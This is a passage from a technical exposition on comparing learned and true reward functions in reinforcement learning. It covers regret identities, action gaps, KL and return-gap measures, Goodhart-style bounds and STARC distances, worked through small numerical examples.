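Let π be an optimal policy for the learned reward R2, and let V* be the optimal value under R1. The derivation compares π with V* one step at a time, and the shortfall is zero for greedy actions.

1. In any state, the loss from following π splits into two parts: V*(s) − V^π(s) = g(s, π(s)) + γE[V*(s′) − V^π(s′)]. The first is the cost of the present choice if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The second is the further loss because it doesn't.
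2. The second part has the same form as the left-hand side, one step later. Substituting again and again gives the regret as E[g(s₀, a₀) + γg(s₁, a₁) + γ²g(s₂, a₂) + …], along the path that π takes.
3. Let d(s) be the discounted expected number of visits that π makes to s, times 1 − γ, so that these numbers add up to 1. Then

regret = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s) g(s, π(s)).

*Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) proves its version with the same recursion. The result is a special case of the performance-difference identity, which holds for any two policies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* credits this identity to Kakade and Langford, although earlier proofs had used it implicitly. In tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, as in *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the regret is the expected sum of the shortfalls.

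The formula holds for both learned rewards in the flat. In the kitchen, Q* is 10 for staying and 8.1 for moving, so moving has a shortfall of 1.9. The robot that always moves spends 0.474 of its discounted time there, so its regret is 0.474 × 1.9 / 0.1 = 9. In the hall, staying has a shortfall of 0.9. The robot that always stays spends all its time there, so its regret is 1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

The visits must be those of the policy in use. With the kitchen policy's visits, the first calculation would give 0.9 × 1.9 / 0.1 = 17.1, more than the robot can lose. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) uses a second form of the identity, which takes the optimal policy's visits. It measures how much the agent would gain in each state by taking the optimal action for one step and then going back to π. For the robot that always moves, staying in the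 kitchen for one step gains 1, and 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 is again 9. But this gain depends on the value of π, so one has to recompute it for every learned reward, while the Q* shortfalls depend only on the true reward.

The formula separates how often the agent chooses a suboptimal action from how large the shortfall is when it does. Suppose 5% of the discounted steps under π involve a suboptimal choice, and γ = 0.9. The regret is 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.005 if each such choice has a shortfall of 0.01, and 1 if each has a shortfall of 2. For shortfalls between these values, the same mismatch allows any regret from 0.005 to 1, a 200-fold range.

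The frequency of mistakes determines the loss only if all mistakes reduce the return by the same amount. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs such an environment for one of its proofs, where the loss is the frequency of mistakes times a constant. Frequency also gives a useful upper limit on the loss in one-step problems. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no mistake reduces the return by more than 1, so an agent that chooses badly 5% of the time loses at most 0.05. The limit is much weaker with many steps. At γ = 0.9, a single mistake can have a shortfall of up to 10, so the same agent could lose up to 5, half of the highest possible return.

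Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) encountered this problem in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They tested several inverse reinforcement learning methods on a sailing task, in which a boat must reach a goal quickly under changing wind. The true reward includes a penalty of 100,000 for sailing straight into the wind. For each method, they report the share of states in which the learned greedy action matches the expert's, and the learned policy's return under the true reward. The expert's return is −11.76.

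| Method | Share of states that match | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, approximate gradient | 93.91% | −11.76 |
| Policy matching, one-step gradient | 93.91% | −416.44 |
| Multiplicative weights, approximate gradient | 85.43% | −395.45 |

The first two methods have the same matching score, averaged over ten runs, but the first performs as well as the expert and the second performs far worse. The third has more than twice as many mismatches as the second and a slightly better return. Ratia and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a few wrong actions that sail the boat against the wind. They warn that the matching score can mislead for this reason and because some states have more than one optimal action. Since the first method loses nothing, its 6% mismatch rate must come from ties, near ties or states the boat rarely reaches.

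### When wrong values give the right action

A learned reward can have badly wrong Q* values and no mismatch. Farahmand explains when this happens using the action gap, which in a state with two actions is the difference between their true Q* values. As with small changes to a reward, errors of at most ε cannot reverse the order of the actions if the gap exceeds 2ε, so improving the estimates further doesn't change the choice. If the gap is smaller than 2ε, the agent may choose the wrong action, but that action's true Q* value is at most 2ε below the better one's.

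Either way the shortfall is at most 2ε in every state, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This is the standard bound, which the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) derive from errors in Q*. It covers the worst case, in which every state the agent visits has a near tie and the agent picks the worse action. Farahmand improves on it by assuming that near ties are rare. Suppose the share of states with a gap above zero but no larger than t is at most c·t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants and states are weighted by how often the optimal policy visits them in the long run. The agent loses value only in states with a gap above zero but no larger than 2ε. These make up at most c(2ε)^ζ of the total, and the shortfall in each is at most 2ε, so the average shortfall is at most c(2ε)^(1+ζ). Converting the optimal policy's visits into those of the policy in use adds a further constant factor,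 which can be large. With ζ = 1, halving the error in Q* cuts the bound on regret to a quarter.

He illustrates this with a random walk on a chain of 500 states, with γ = 0.95. After k rounds of value iteration, the error in Q* has shrunk roughly as 0.95^k and the lost return roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). After 100 rounds, these factors are about 0.006 and 0.00008.

The theorem covers only two actions, but the 2ε threshold holds for any number of actions if one measures the gap between the best action and the second best. When Schaul and colleagues used a training method that artificially lowers the values of non-optimal actions, and so widens the gaps, the greedy action switched in far fewer states per update, which is consistent with the theorem.

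When comparing rewards, Q* under R2 serves as the estimate. R4 then has an error of 9, because it values a at 10 instead of 1, and the bound allows a loss of 18 although the true loss is 0. Before using the bound, one should put both rewards on the same scale and remove any shaping.

### A smooth version that includes the other actions

Mismatch jumps when a tie breaks, as the optimal policy itself does, and it is blind to everything below the best action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses a measure without these two properties. It replaces each greedy policy with a Boltzmann policy, which in one-step problems is the smoothed policy from the previous section with β = 1/α:

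π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and a larger β makes the policy greedier. It then compares the policies π1 and π2 for the two rewards by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(R1, R2) = Σ v(s) Σ π2(a | s) log(π2(a | s) / π1(a | s)),

where the first sum runs over states with weights v(s), and the second over actions. The distance is large if π2 often takes actions that are improbable under π1. For the one-step example, with natural logarithms and a weight of 1:

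| Learned reward | Greedy-action mismatch | Return lost under R1 | KL, β = 10 | KL, β = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 = (0.99, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 10.0 |
| R3 = (1, 0, 0.99) | 0 | 0 | 4.70 | 0.045 |
| R4 = (10, 9.9, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.00005 |

At β = 10 the KL distance reverses the order of R2 and R3, so that R3 is now farther from R1. Exchanging a and b hardly matters, because the policies for R1 and R2 both take each of these actions about half the time. R3 is far from R1 because its policy takes the worthless action c almost half the time. At β = 1000 the policies are nearly greedy, and R2 is again farther from R1. No value of β is neutral, because β sets how much the lower-ranked actions count. As β grows further, the KL distance grows without limit wherever the greedy actions differ, so it does not converge to the mismatch. The total variation distance between the Boltzmann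 policies does converge to the mismatch with ties split evenly.

As in the earlier comparison of smoothed policies, shaping does not change the KL distance but scale does, so R4 is not at distance zero from R1. Dividing each reward by its range first would remove the effect of scale. The KL distance is also not symmetric. At β = 10, the distance between R1 and R4 is 0.089 in the direction used above and 0.098 in the other.

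*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* suggests weights that grow with the number of visits to a state, because a predictor has little data about rarely visited states and should not be penalised heavily for errors there. This weighting is fair to the predictor but less convincing for judging whether a reward is safe to optimise, since a boat that seldom meets a headwind can still lose most of its return when it does.

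In one-step problems, a small KL distance guarantees a small loss. The two probabilities of any action differ by at most δ, the square root of half the KL distance. With m actions and δ below 1/m, the loss is at most (1/β) log((1 + mδ)/(1 − mδ)). For R2 at β = 10, this bound is 0.03 and the actual loss is 0.01. A small loss does not guarantee a small KL distance, since R3 is 4.70 away and an agent that follows R3's greedy action loses nothing.

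## Measuring the gap in return

Two measures use return directly, so they account for how much each wrong action reduces return, which a count of wrong greedy actions alone does not. The regret of the optimised policy is the return an agent loses under the true reward by optimising the learned one. The largest return gap is the largest difference between any single policy's returns under the two rewards.

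### The regret of the optimised policy

Let π1 be an optimal policy for the true reward R1, and π2 an optimal policy for the learned reward R2. The regret of the optimised policy is

regret(R1, R2) = J1(π1) − J1(π2).

In the one-step example, the regret is 0.01 for R2 and 0 for R3 and R4, as before.

Regret is the number that matters to an engineer who is about to train an agent on R2 and expects training to succeed. It depends on R2 only through R2's optimal policies, so rescaling or shaping R2 does not change it. For the same reason, R3 gets a perfect score on regret, as it did in the comparison of optimal policies.

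### Why regret is not a pseudometric

Regret depends on which of the two rewards is the true one. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup, and considers two learned rewards. Both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Suppose the expert's true reward is R1, with the muffin as a, the cake as b and the soup as c. An agent that optimises either learned reward takes the cake and loses 0.01 under R1. In the other direction, the expert's choice of the muffin loses 0.01 under the first learned reward and 1 under the second.

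Lazzati and colleagues use this reverse direction because in inverse reinforcement learning one can observe the expert's policy but not the true reward. They call the result the (non)compatibility of a reward with the expert. It doesn't bound the loss under the true reward, since a constant reward has a (non)compatibility of zero with every expert.

Regret also violates the triangle inequality. Add a fourth action, d, that is always worthless, and consider three rewards:

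| Reward | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Learned | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

Optimising the proxy loses 0.01 under the true reward, and optimising the learned reward loses 0.01 under the proxy. But optimising the learned reward loses 1 under the true reward, the maximum possible. A useless learned reward can therefore score well on a benchmark that measures regret against a proxy, even if the proxy itself is good.

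When R2 has several optimal policies, the regret depends on which one the agent follows. If R2 is constant, every policy is optimal, so the regret can be anything from 0 to the full range of returns under R1. Assuming the best case gives a constant reward a perfect score, as with the nearest-pair distance. Assuming the worst case is safer, but it takes another round of planning to find the policy with the lowest return under R1 among those that use only actions that are greedy under R2.

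The other repairs also have drawbacks. Taking the larger of the regrets in the two directions makes the measure symmetric, but the reverse regret is in the units of R2. If we multiply R2 by 100, the agent behaves exactly as before, but the symmetric measure rises from 0.01 to 1. Dividing each reward by its range first removes this effect, though it requires finding the best and worst policies under both rewards. The triangle inequality still fails, because all three rewards in the table above have a range of 1 and each regret is the same in both directions.

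One could also force the triangle inequality by allowing detours, so that the distance between two rewards is the lowest total regret along any chain of rewards that connects them. This makes every distance zero. Shrinking R1 to εR1 costs nothing, because the optimal policies stay the same. Going from εR1 to εR2 costs at most ε times the range of R1, and growing back from εR2 to R2 is again free. As ε shrinks, so does the total. (Dividing by the range blocks this shortcut, but in the four-action example one can still change the reward gradually, so that the best action switches only at near ties, and bring the total as close to zero as one likes.)

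### The rollout method

Engineers can compute π2 exactly in a small environment. In a large one, they usually estimate the regret by training a policy on R2 and averaging the returns that its runs, or rollouts, earn under R1. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and note that the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning used it.

Most of the effort goes into the training. In *Reward Compatibility*, estimating the return of a fixed policy to within ε takes on the order of H²/ε² episodes of H steps each, however many states there are. The paper's algorithm for finding the best return under a single reward needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, that is about 4,000 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. The engineer has to repeat this training for every learned reward.

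The larger problem is that the trained policy, π̂, is usually not optimal for R2. The loss that the engineer observes therefore has two parts:

J1(π1) − J1(π̂) = [J1(π1) − J1(π2)] + [J1(π2) − J1(π̂)]

The first bracket is the regret, which is the fault of the reward. The second is the effect of imperfect training. The rollouts reveal only the sum, and the second bracket can have either sign:

- R4 is a scaled copy of the true reward. If training on it gets stuck on c, the observed loss is 1, and a perfect reward looks useless.
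- The reward (0, 0, 1) asks for the worst action. If the policy starts out choosing a and training fails to change it, the observed loss is 0, and a useless reward looks perfect.

Under R3, action c is worth only 0.01 less than the best action, so a policy that chooses c is almost optimal for R3 but gets nothing under R1. Lazzati and colleagues make the same point in general. Training finds only a nearly optimal policy, so even a reward whose only optimal policy is the expert's may offer no guarantee about the policy that training produces.

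The engineer can partly check the optimiser by scoring π̂ under R2 as well. If any other policy, such as one trained on R1, earns more under R2 than π̂ does, the optimiser has failed and the engineer should not blame the reward. If no such policy turns up, the optimiser may still have failed.

The result also holds only for the environment used in the test. Gleave and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. If the reward depends only on the state, all policies have the same return, and every learned reward has a regret of zero. As one remedy, they mention training and testing in a second environment. This makes the test more demanding, but it still covers only the environments tried.

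### The largest return gap

The largest return gap between two rewards is

D(R1, R2) = max |J1(π) − J2(π)|, over all policies π.

Unlike regret, it is a pseudometric. It is symmetric because of the absolute value, and it obeys the triangle inequality because J1 − J3 = (J1 − J2) + (J2 − J3) for every policy.

It may seem that one has to check every policy, but return is linear in the reward. J1(π) − J2(π) is therefore simply the return of π under the difference reward R1 − R2, and two ordinary planning problems give the answer:

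1. Subtract R2 from R1 at every step.
2. Find the highest return that any policy can get under R1 − R2.
3. Find the lowest one, by reversing all the signs, maximising again and reversing the sign of the result.
4. Take whichever of the two is larger in absolute value.

In the flat, the true reward gives 1 for staying in the kitchen, and one learned reward gives 1 for every move. The difference reward is 1 for staying in the kitchen, −1 for every move and 0 for waiting in the hall. The highest return under it comes from going to the kitchen and staying there, which gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The lowest comes from moving back and forth forever, which gives −10. The largest return gap is therefore 10.

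The table adds two other rewards for the flat from earlier sections. The second-to-last column gives the range of R1 − R2, which is the highest difference minus the lowest.

| Learned reward | Highest J1 − J2 | Lowest J1 − J2 | Largest return gap | Range of R1 − R2 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for every move | 8 | −10 | 10 | 18 | 9 |
| Pays for staying in either room | 0 | −10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
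| True reward, shaped with a hall potential of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In a large environment, the planning steps again require training, and the optimiser may fail. But here imperfect training can only make the gap look too small, because every policy tried gives a lower bound on the largest gap. The method also needs the value of R1 at every training step, whereas the rollout method needs it only to score the finished policy.

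### The picture with occupancy measures

The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex shape with flat sides. Each corner belongs to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. In the one-step example, the shape is a triangle with corners a, b and c. A reward function is a vector in the same space, and a policy's return is how far its point lies in the vector's direction, multiplied by the vector's length. Planning means finding the corner that lies farthest in that direction.

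To find the largest return gap, one looks for the farthest corner in either direction along R1 − R2. To find the regret, one takes the farthest corner in the direction of R2 and measures how far it falls short of the farthest corner in the direction of R1. Turning R2 slightly usually leaves the regret unchanged because the same corner remains farthest, but the regret can jump when another corner becomes farthest. The largest return gap doesn't jump, because by the triangle inequality it changes by at most the largest return gap between the old R2 and the new one.

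### Scale, constant shifts and shaping

The largest return gap is sensitive to reward changes that don't affect behaviour. In the last row of the flat's table, the learned reward ranks all policies correctly, but its gap is as large as those of the two rewards that lose the whole return. Potential shaping shifts all returns by the same amount, here 10, and the gap includes the whole shift. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every return by c/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9, adding 1 creates a gap of 10.

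Using the range of R1 − R2, its highest value minus its lowest across policies, fixes this problem. A shift that is the same for all policies moves both values by the same amount, so the range doesn't change. The range is also a pseudometric and requires no extra planning. It is zero exactly when the two returns differ by the same constant for every policy.

Scale is harder to deal with. For the one-step example, the results are:

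| Learned reward | Regret | Largest return gap | Range of R1 − R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 = (0.99, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| R3 = (1, 0, 0.99) | 0 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| R4 = (10, 9.9, 0) | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Because the gap covers policies that choose b or c, it detects the fault in R3 that regret misses. But it places R4 farthest away, as subtracting the rewards directly did. Like L2 distance, it can be tiny for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. For example, 0.001 × R1 and −0.001 × R1 are only 0.002 apart.

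Regret also depends on scale, but only the scale of the true reward. Lazzati and colleagues consider dividing the policy's return by the best return instead of subtracting, which removes the effect of scale but makes the result depend on constants added to the reward. The agent that optimises R2 gets 99% of the best return under R1. If we add 99 to every reward, it gets 99.99%, although the task is the same. Lazzati and colleagues keep the difference because it is easier to analyse and most of the literature uses it. Dividing the difference by the range of the reward solves both problems, and the next section applies this idea to all pairs of policies.

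### Where the measure comes from

Zhao, Wang and Bai introduced a slightly stricter version, d^all, in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* For each policy and time step, they take the absolute difference between the policy's value functions under the two rewards and average it over the states the policy visits at that step. The distance is the largest of these averages over all time steps and policies. If the starting state is fixed, the average at the first time step equals the absolute difference in return, so d^all is at least as large as the return gap.

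The stricter distance can be larger than the return gap. Suppose a task always lasts two steps. The first reward function gives 1 for the first step and 0 for the second, and the second reward function does the opposite. Every policy has a return of 1 under both, so the return gap is 0. But at the second step, the remaining value is 0 under the first reward function and 1 under the second, so the stricter distance is 1.

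*Reward Compatibility* credits the definition to Zhao, Wang and Bai but gives the simpler formula with the two returns. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, an earlier paper by the same group (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), uses a stricter distance than both. Up to a scaling factor, it is the largest expected sum of |R1 − R2| along the path of any policy. Because the absolute value applies to each step, an error in one place cannot cancel an error in another. This makes the distance very sensitive to shaping. With discounting, the distance for the shaped reward in the flat is about 95, because the robot that moves back and forth collects errors of 10 and 9 in turn. The return gap is 10 and the regret is 0.

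### Regret is at most twice the largest gap

A small return gap guarantees a small regret. To see why, add and subtract the returns of both policies under R2:

J1(π1) − J1(π2) = [J1(π1) − J2(π1)] + [J2(π1) − J2(π2)] + [J2(π2) − J1(π2)]

1. The first bracket compares two returns of the same policy, so it is at most D(R1, R2).
2. The second is at most zero, because π2 is optimal for R2.
3. The third again compares two returns of the same policy, so it is at most D(R1, R2).

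The regret is therefore at most 2D(R1, R2). No smaller factor would work in general. If the true reward for two actions is (1, 0) and the learned reward is (0.49, 0.51), the largest gap is 0.51 and the regret is 1.

The first and third brackets sum to the difference J1 − J2 at π1 minus the same difference at π2, so their sum cannot exceed the range of R1 − R2. This bound is never worse than twice the gap, and constants and shaping don't affect it. In the flat, for the reward function that gives reward for staying, the bound is 10, while the true loss is 9 and twice the gap is 20. For the shaped reward, the bound is 0, which is correct.

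The derivation also covers imperfect training. If the trained policy's return under R2 is δ below the best possible, the second bracket is at most δ, and the loss is at most 2D(R1, R2) + δ. R3 has a regret of 0 despite the risk that an agent settles on c, but its gap of 0.99 reflects that risk.

Langlois uses the same three brackets in *Bounding Goodhart’s Law*, a post about the worry that optimising a slightly wrong reward might lead to a very bad policy. If each bracket is at most ε, the regret is at most 3ε. If each learned reward differs from the true one by less than ε, the policy is optimal for the learned reward, and return means the average reward per step, then the regret is below 2ε. If return is a discounted sum instead, errors add up over time and the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for γ = 0.9 and 200ε for γ = 0.99.

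The condition is demanding because it applies to every step, including steps missing from the training data. A low average error on a data set is a much weaker condition. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that for any fixed average error, some realistic data distributions still allow a large regret.

The brackets show, however, that underestimating the reward does harm only along the path of π1, and overestimating it only along the path of π2. Optimisation favours steps with a high learned reward, so overestimates are more dangerous. The argument also doesn't require π1 to be optimal, so any reference policy can replace it. With a human's policy, for example, the result bounds how much worse than the human the agent can be.

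Zhao, Wang and Bai use this asymmetry by requiring the learned reward never to exceed the true one, which makes the third bracket zero or negative. The two rewards then need to agree on only one good policy, π1. If its values under the two rewards differ by at most ε, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most ε. Their algorithms meet the requirement, with high probability, by subtracting a penalty from the learned reward wherever data are scarce. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward would also meet it, but would lower J2(π1) and so increase the first bracket.

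### When a modest error costs all the return

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a case in which a small mistake in the reward leads to the worst possible policy. The mistake is to reward something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal.

The environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an instrumental state, where the reward is −1, and from the instrumental state it can reach the terminal goal, where the reward is a large value M. It then returns to the common state, which again takes a long time to leave. The agent can also choose to stay in the common or the instrumental state. Return is the average reward per step.

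For example, suppose M is 100 and a round trip takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state. A learned reward is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it equals M/20 = 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making the round trip | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 5 |

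An agent that optimises the learned reward stays in the instrumental state forever and never collects the 100. Its average true reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

The error of 6 is large compared with the returns, though it looks modest next to rewards that run from −1 to 100. Because the agent can reach the terminal goal only once in 100 steps, all average true rewards lie between −1 and 0.99. The largest return gap is 6, about three times this range, so the bound rightly does not rule out even the largest possible regret. A smaller error would also make the agent stay in the instrumental state, since it prefers to do so once the reward there exceeds about 1.01. If that reward is 1.02, the range of R1 − R2 is 2.02 and the regret is 1.99, so the bound is almost exact.

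If policies are plotted by their occupancy measures (here the long-run share of time in each state), the achievable points form a very flat triangle, because no policy can spend much time at the terminal goal. The true reward points almost straight up, towards the corner for the round-trip policy. The triangle's upper edge is nearly horizontal, so turning the reward slightly towards the instrumental state makes it optimal to stay in that state instead.

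Like the earlier bonus for entering the kitchen, the bonus for the instrumental state does not come from a potential. The agent can collect this bonus repeatedly without leaving the state and coming back, because the learned reward includes it at every step the agent spends there.

Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning rewards produce this kind of error. In these methods, people compare short clips of behaviour, and their answers are assumed to depend only on the rewards within the clips. But people may also consider what they expect to happen next. Suppose they do, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state. If the comparisons link all states and there are enough data, the learned reward equals the optimal value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state environment, an agent trained on that reward gets the worst possible return whenever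 M is above a threshold, about 1.01 in the example.

The proof covers only this environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and an agent can stay in useful but unrewarding ones. They also concede that their formal definition of the mistake, an exact mixture of reward and value, is probably too narrow for real learned rewards.

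## Comparing how two rewards rank all policies

The regret of the optimised policy doesn't reflect how the rewards rank policies below the best one, and the largest return gap changes when a reward is rescaled or shaped. An engineer who doesn't expect training to reach the optimum needs a measure that covers all policies, as the gap does, but is unaffected by reward changes that preserve their ranking. Skalse and colleagues use one such measure, the worst-case ranking regret, and construct a family of distances that bound it from above and below.

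### Worst-case ranking regret

Start with any policy π1 and move to any policy π2 whose return under the learned reward R2 is at least as high. The worst-case ranking regret, W, is the most that such a move can lose under the true reward R1, as a share of the range of R1:

W(R1, R2) = max [J1(π1) − J1(π2)] / [max J1 − min J1], over all pairs with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1).

The move represents a training run, which starts from some policy and raises the return under R2, perhaps without getting near the optimum. W is the worst possible result of such a run, and it lies between 0 and 1. Unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, W is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Going from the best policy under R1 to the best policy under R2 is one of the permitted moves, so W is at least the regret of the optimised policy as a share of the range.

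In the one-step example, R1 = (1, 0.99, 0) has a range of 1. With R2 = (0.99, 1, 0), moving from a to b loses 0.01 under R1, as before. But b returns 1 under R2, and the new policy only has to match a's return of 0.99, so it can sometimes choose c, which returns 0. Choosing b with probability 0.99 and c with probability 0.01 returns exactly 0.99 under R2 and 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 under R1. The loss is 0.0199, about twice the regret.

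R3 = (1, 0, 0.99) rules out a move from a to c, because a returns 1 under R3 and c returns 0.99. But suppose the agent starts from a policy that chooses a with probability 0.99 and b with probability 0.01. This policy returns 0.99 under R3 and 0.9999 under R1. Moving to c keeps the return under R3 at 0.99 but lowers the return under R1 to 0, a loss of 0.9999. R3 had a perfect score on regret, but under this measure it is almost as bad as a reward can be. R4, which is R1 times ten, has a W of 0.

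In a small environment, linear programming can find the worst pair of policies and so compute W exactly, because both returns are linear in the occupancy measures. This becomes impractical when there are many states. W is not a pseudometric, because it isn't symmetric. If the learned reward is constant, every move is permitted and W is 1, whereas if the true reward is constant, no move can lower the true return.

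### The STARC construction

A STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance first converts each reward to a standard form, which is the same for all rewards that rank policies identically, and then measures how far apart the two standard forms are. By the ranking theorem in the first section, the standard form has to remove potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling, and nothing else.

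The first step removes shaping and redistribution. Rewards that differ only in these two ways form a class, and a canonicalisation function c maps every reward to one representative of its class. Skalse and colleagues require three things of it:

- c is linear.
- c(R) differs from R only by shaping and redistribution.
- c(R1) = c(R2) exactly when R1 and R2 differ only by shaping and redistribution.

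They give a formula that works for any fixed policy π, which they call value-adjusted levelling:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

Here S′ is the random next state, and V^π is the value function of π under R. The engineer must use the same π for both rewards, but π doesn't have to be good at the task. The result is the advantage of action a, which is how much the agent gains by taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

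Averaging over S′ removes the effect of redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s) in every state. The lower values change −V^π(s) + γV^π(S′) by Φ(s) − γΦ(S′), which cancels the amount added to the reward.

In the flat, let π be the policy of staying in whichever room the robot is in. Under the true reward, V^π is 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. Moving out of the hall gets 0 − 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, moving out of the kitchen gets 0 − 10 + 0 = −10, and staying gets 0 in both rooms. Under the shaped version with a hall potential of 10, which subtracts 10 for moving to the kitchen, V^π is −10 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. Moving out of the hall gets −10 + 10 + 9 = 9, and moving out of the kitchen gets 9 − 10 − 9 = −10. The two rewards have the same representative, even though they looked very different.

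Another option is to pick the member of the class with the smallest L2 length. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one. For some other norms there can be several, and Skalse and Abate give the L∞ norm, which is the size of the largest entry, as an example. The minimal version gives tighter bounds on regret, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it takes too long to compute. It is easy to compute in the one-step example, where shaping can only add the same number to all three rewards. The length is smallest when their mean is zero, so the minimal version subtracts the mean. Value-adjusted levelling does the same if π chooses each action with equal probability.

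The second step divides the representative by its length under some norm, which removes scale. A representative that is zero everywhere, such as that of a constant reward, stays unchanged. The third step measures the distance between the results for the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues allow any norm in the second step. In the third, they allow any norm, or any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between the two rewards.

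Using the L2 norm in both steps gives these results for the one-step example:

| Reward | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the length | Distance from R1 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 = (1, 0.99, 0) | (0.337, 0.327, −0.663) | (0.414, 0.402, −0.816) | 0 | 0 |
| R2 = (0.99, 1, 0) | (0.327, 0.337, −0.663) | (0.402, 0.414, −0.816) | 0.017 | 0.0199 |
| R3 = (1, 0, 0.99) | (0.337, −0.663, 0.327) | (0.414, −0.816, 0.402) | 1.72 | 0.9999 |
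| R4 = (10, 9.9, 0) | (3.367, 3.267, −6.633) | (0.414, 0.402, −0.816) | 0 | 0 |

The largest possible distance is 2, between a reward and its negative. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses the minimal L2 version and halves the result, so the maximum is 1.

The order of the steps matters because shaping changes both the length and the direction of a reward. Dividing by length alone left the flat's true reward and its shaped version 1.36 apart, but their distance is 0 if one canonicalises first.

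A constant reward stays at the origin, so its distance from every non-constant reward is 1. It is therefore closer to R1 than R3 is, even though W is at its maximum when the learned reward is constant. For this reason, distances above about 1 should not be interpreted too precisely.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if it gives an upper bound on the worst-case ranking regret. There must be a constant U such that, for all rewards R1 and R2 and all policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

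J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

A distance is complete if it also gives a lower bound. There must be a positive constant L such that, for all R1 and R2, some pair of policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1) has

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

Completeness also requires that two rewards have a distance of 0 if each of them gives all policies the same return. The formulas put the range on the right-hand side to avoid dividing by zero. When the range of R1 isn't zero, the two conditions together say that

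L · d(R1, R2) ≤ W(R1, R2) ≤ U · d(R1, R2).

A small value of a sound distance means that little can go wrong, and a large value of a complete distance means that something can. Soundness alone might satisfy an engineer who only wants to avoid accidents, but it is easy to achieve. For example, the distance that is 0 for rewards with the same ranking and 1 for all others is sound, with U = 1, but it would give both R2 and R3 the maximum value of 1.

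Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. For the distance in the table, and any one-step choice among three actions, W is always between 0.5 and about 1.16 times the distance.

### The angle between two rewards

The proof is easiest to picture in the one-step example, using the triangle of occupancy measures from the previous section. After subtracting each reward's mean, we can draw the reward as an arrow in the plane of the triangle. Policies with equal returns under that reward lie on a straight line at right angles to its arrow.

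The arrows for R1 and R2 are 1.0° apart, so their lines of equal return are almost parallel. Moving along a line of equal return under R2 leaves J2 unchanged but slowly changes J1. The worst move for R2, from a to the mixture of b and c, follows such a line right across the triangle. The arrows for R1 and R3 are 119° apart, so a similar move along a line of equal return under R3 covers nearly the whole range of J1.

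In larger environments, the occupancy measures form a flat-sided shape with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, inside a space with one dimension for every combination of state, action and next state. The part of a reward perpendicular to this shape adds the same amount to every policy's return. By the ranking theorem, shaping and redistribution can change this part and nothing else. Skalse and Abate show that projecting rewards onto the directions of the shape is a canonicalisation. It picks the same representative as the minimal L2 version, because removing the perpendicular part leaves the shortest reward in the class.

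The worst-case regret W is roughly proportional to this angle when the angle is small, but it can't be when the angle is large, because W never exceeds 1. Turning R3 further until it points exactly away from R1 raises the distance from 1.72 to 2 but adds only 0.0001 to W. Skalse and colleagues say that W should be proportional to the angle, but they prove only the pair of bounds.

The upper bound builds on the three brackets from the previous section.

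1. If no entry of two rewards differs by more than δ, no policy's returns differ by more than δ/(1 − γ). With finitely many states and actions, all norms agree up to constant factors. Some constant K therefore exists such that the standardised rewards give every policy returns that differ by at most K · d.
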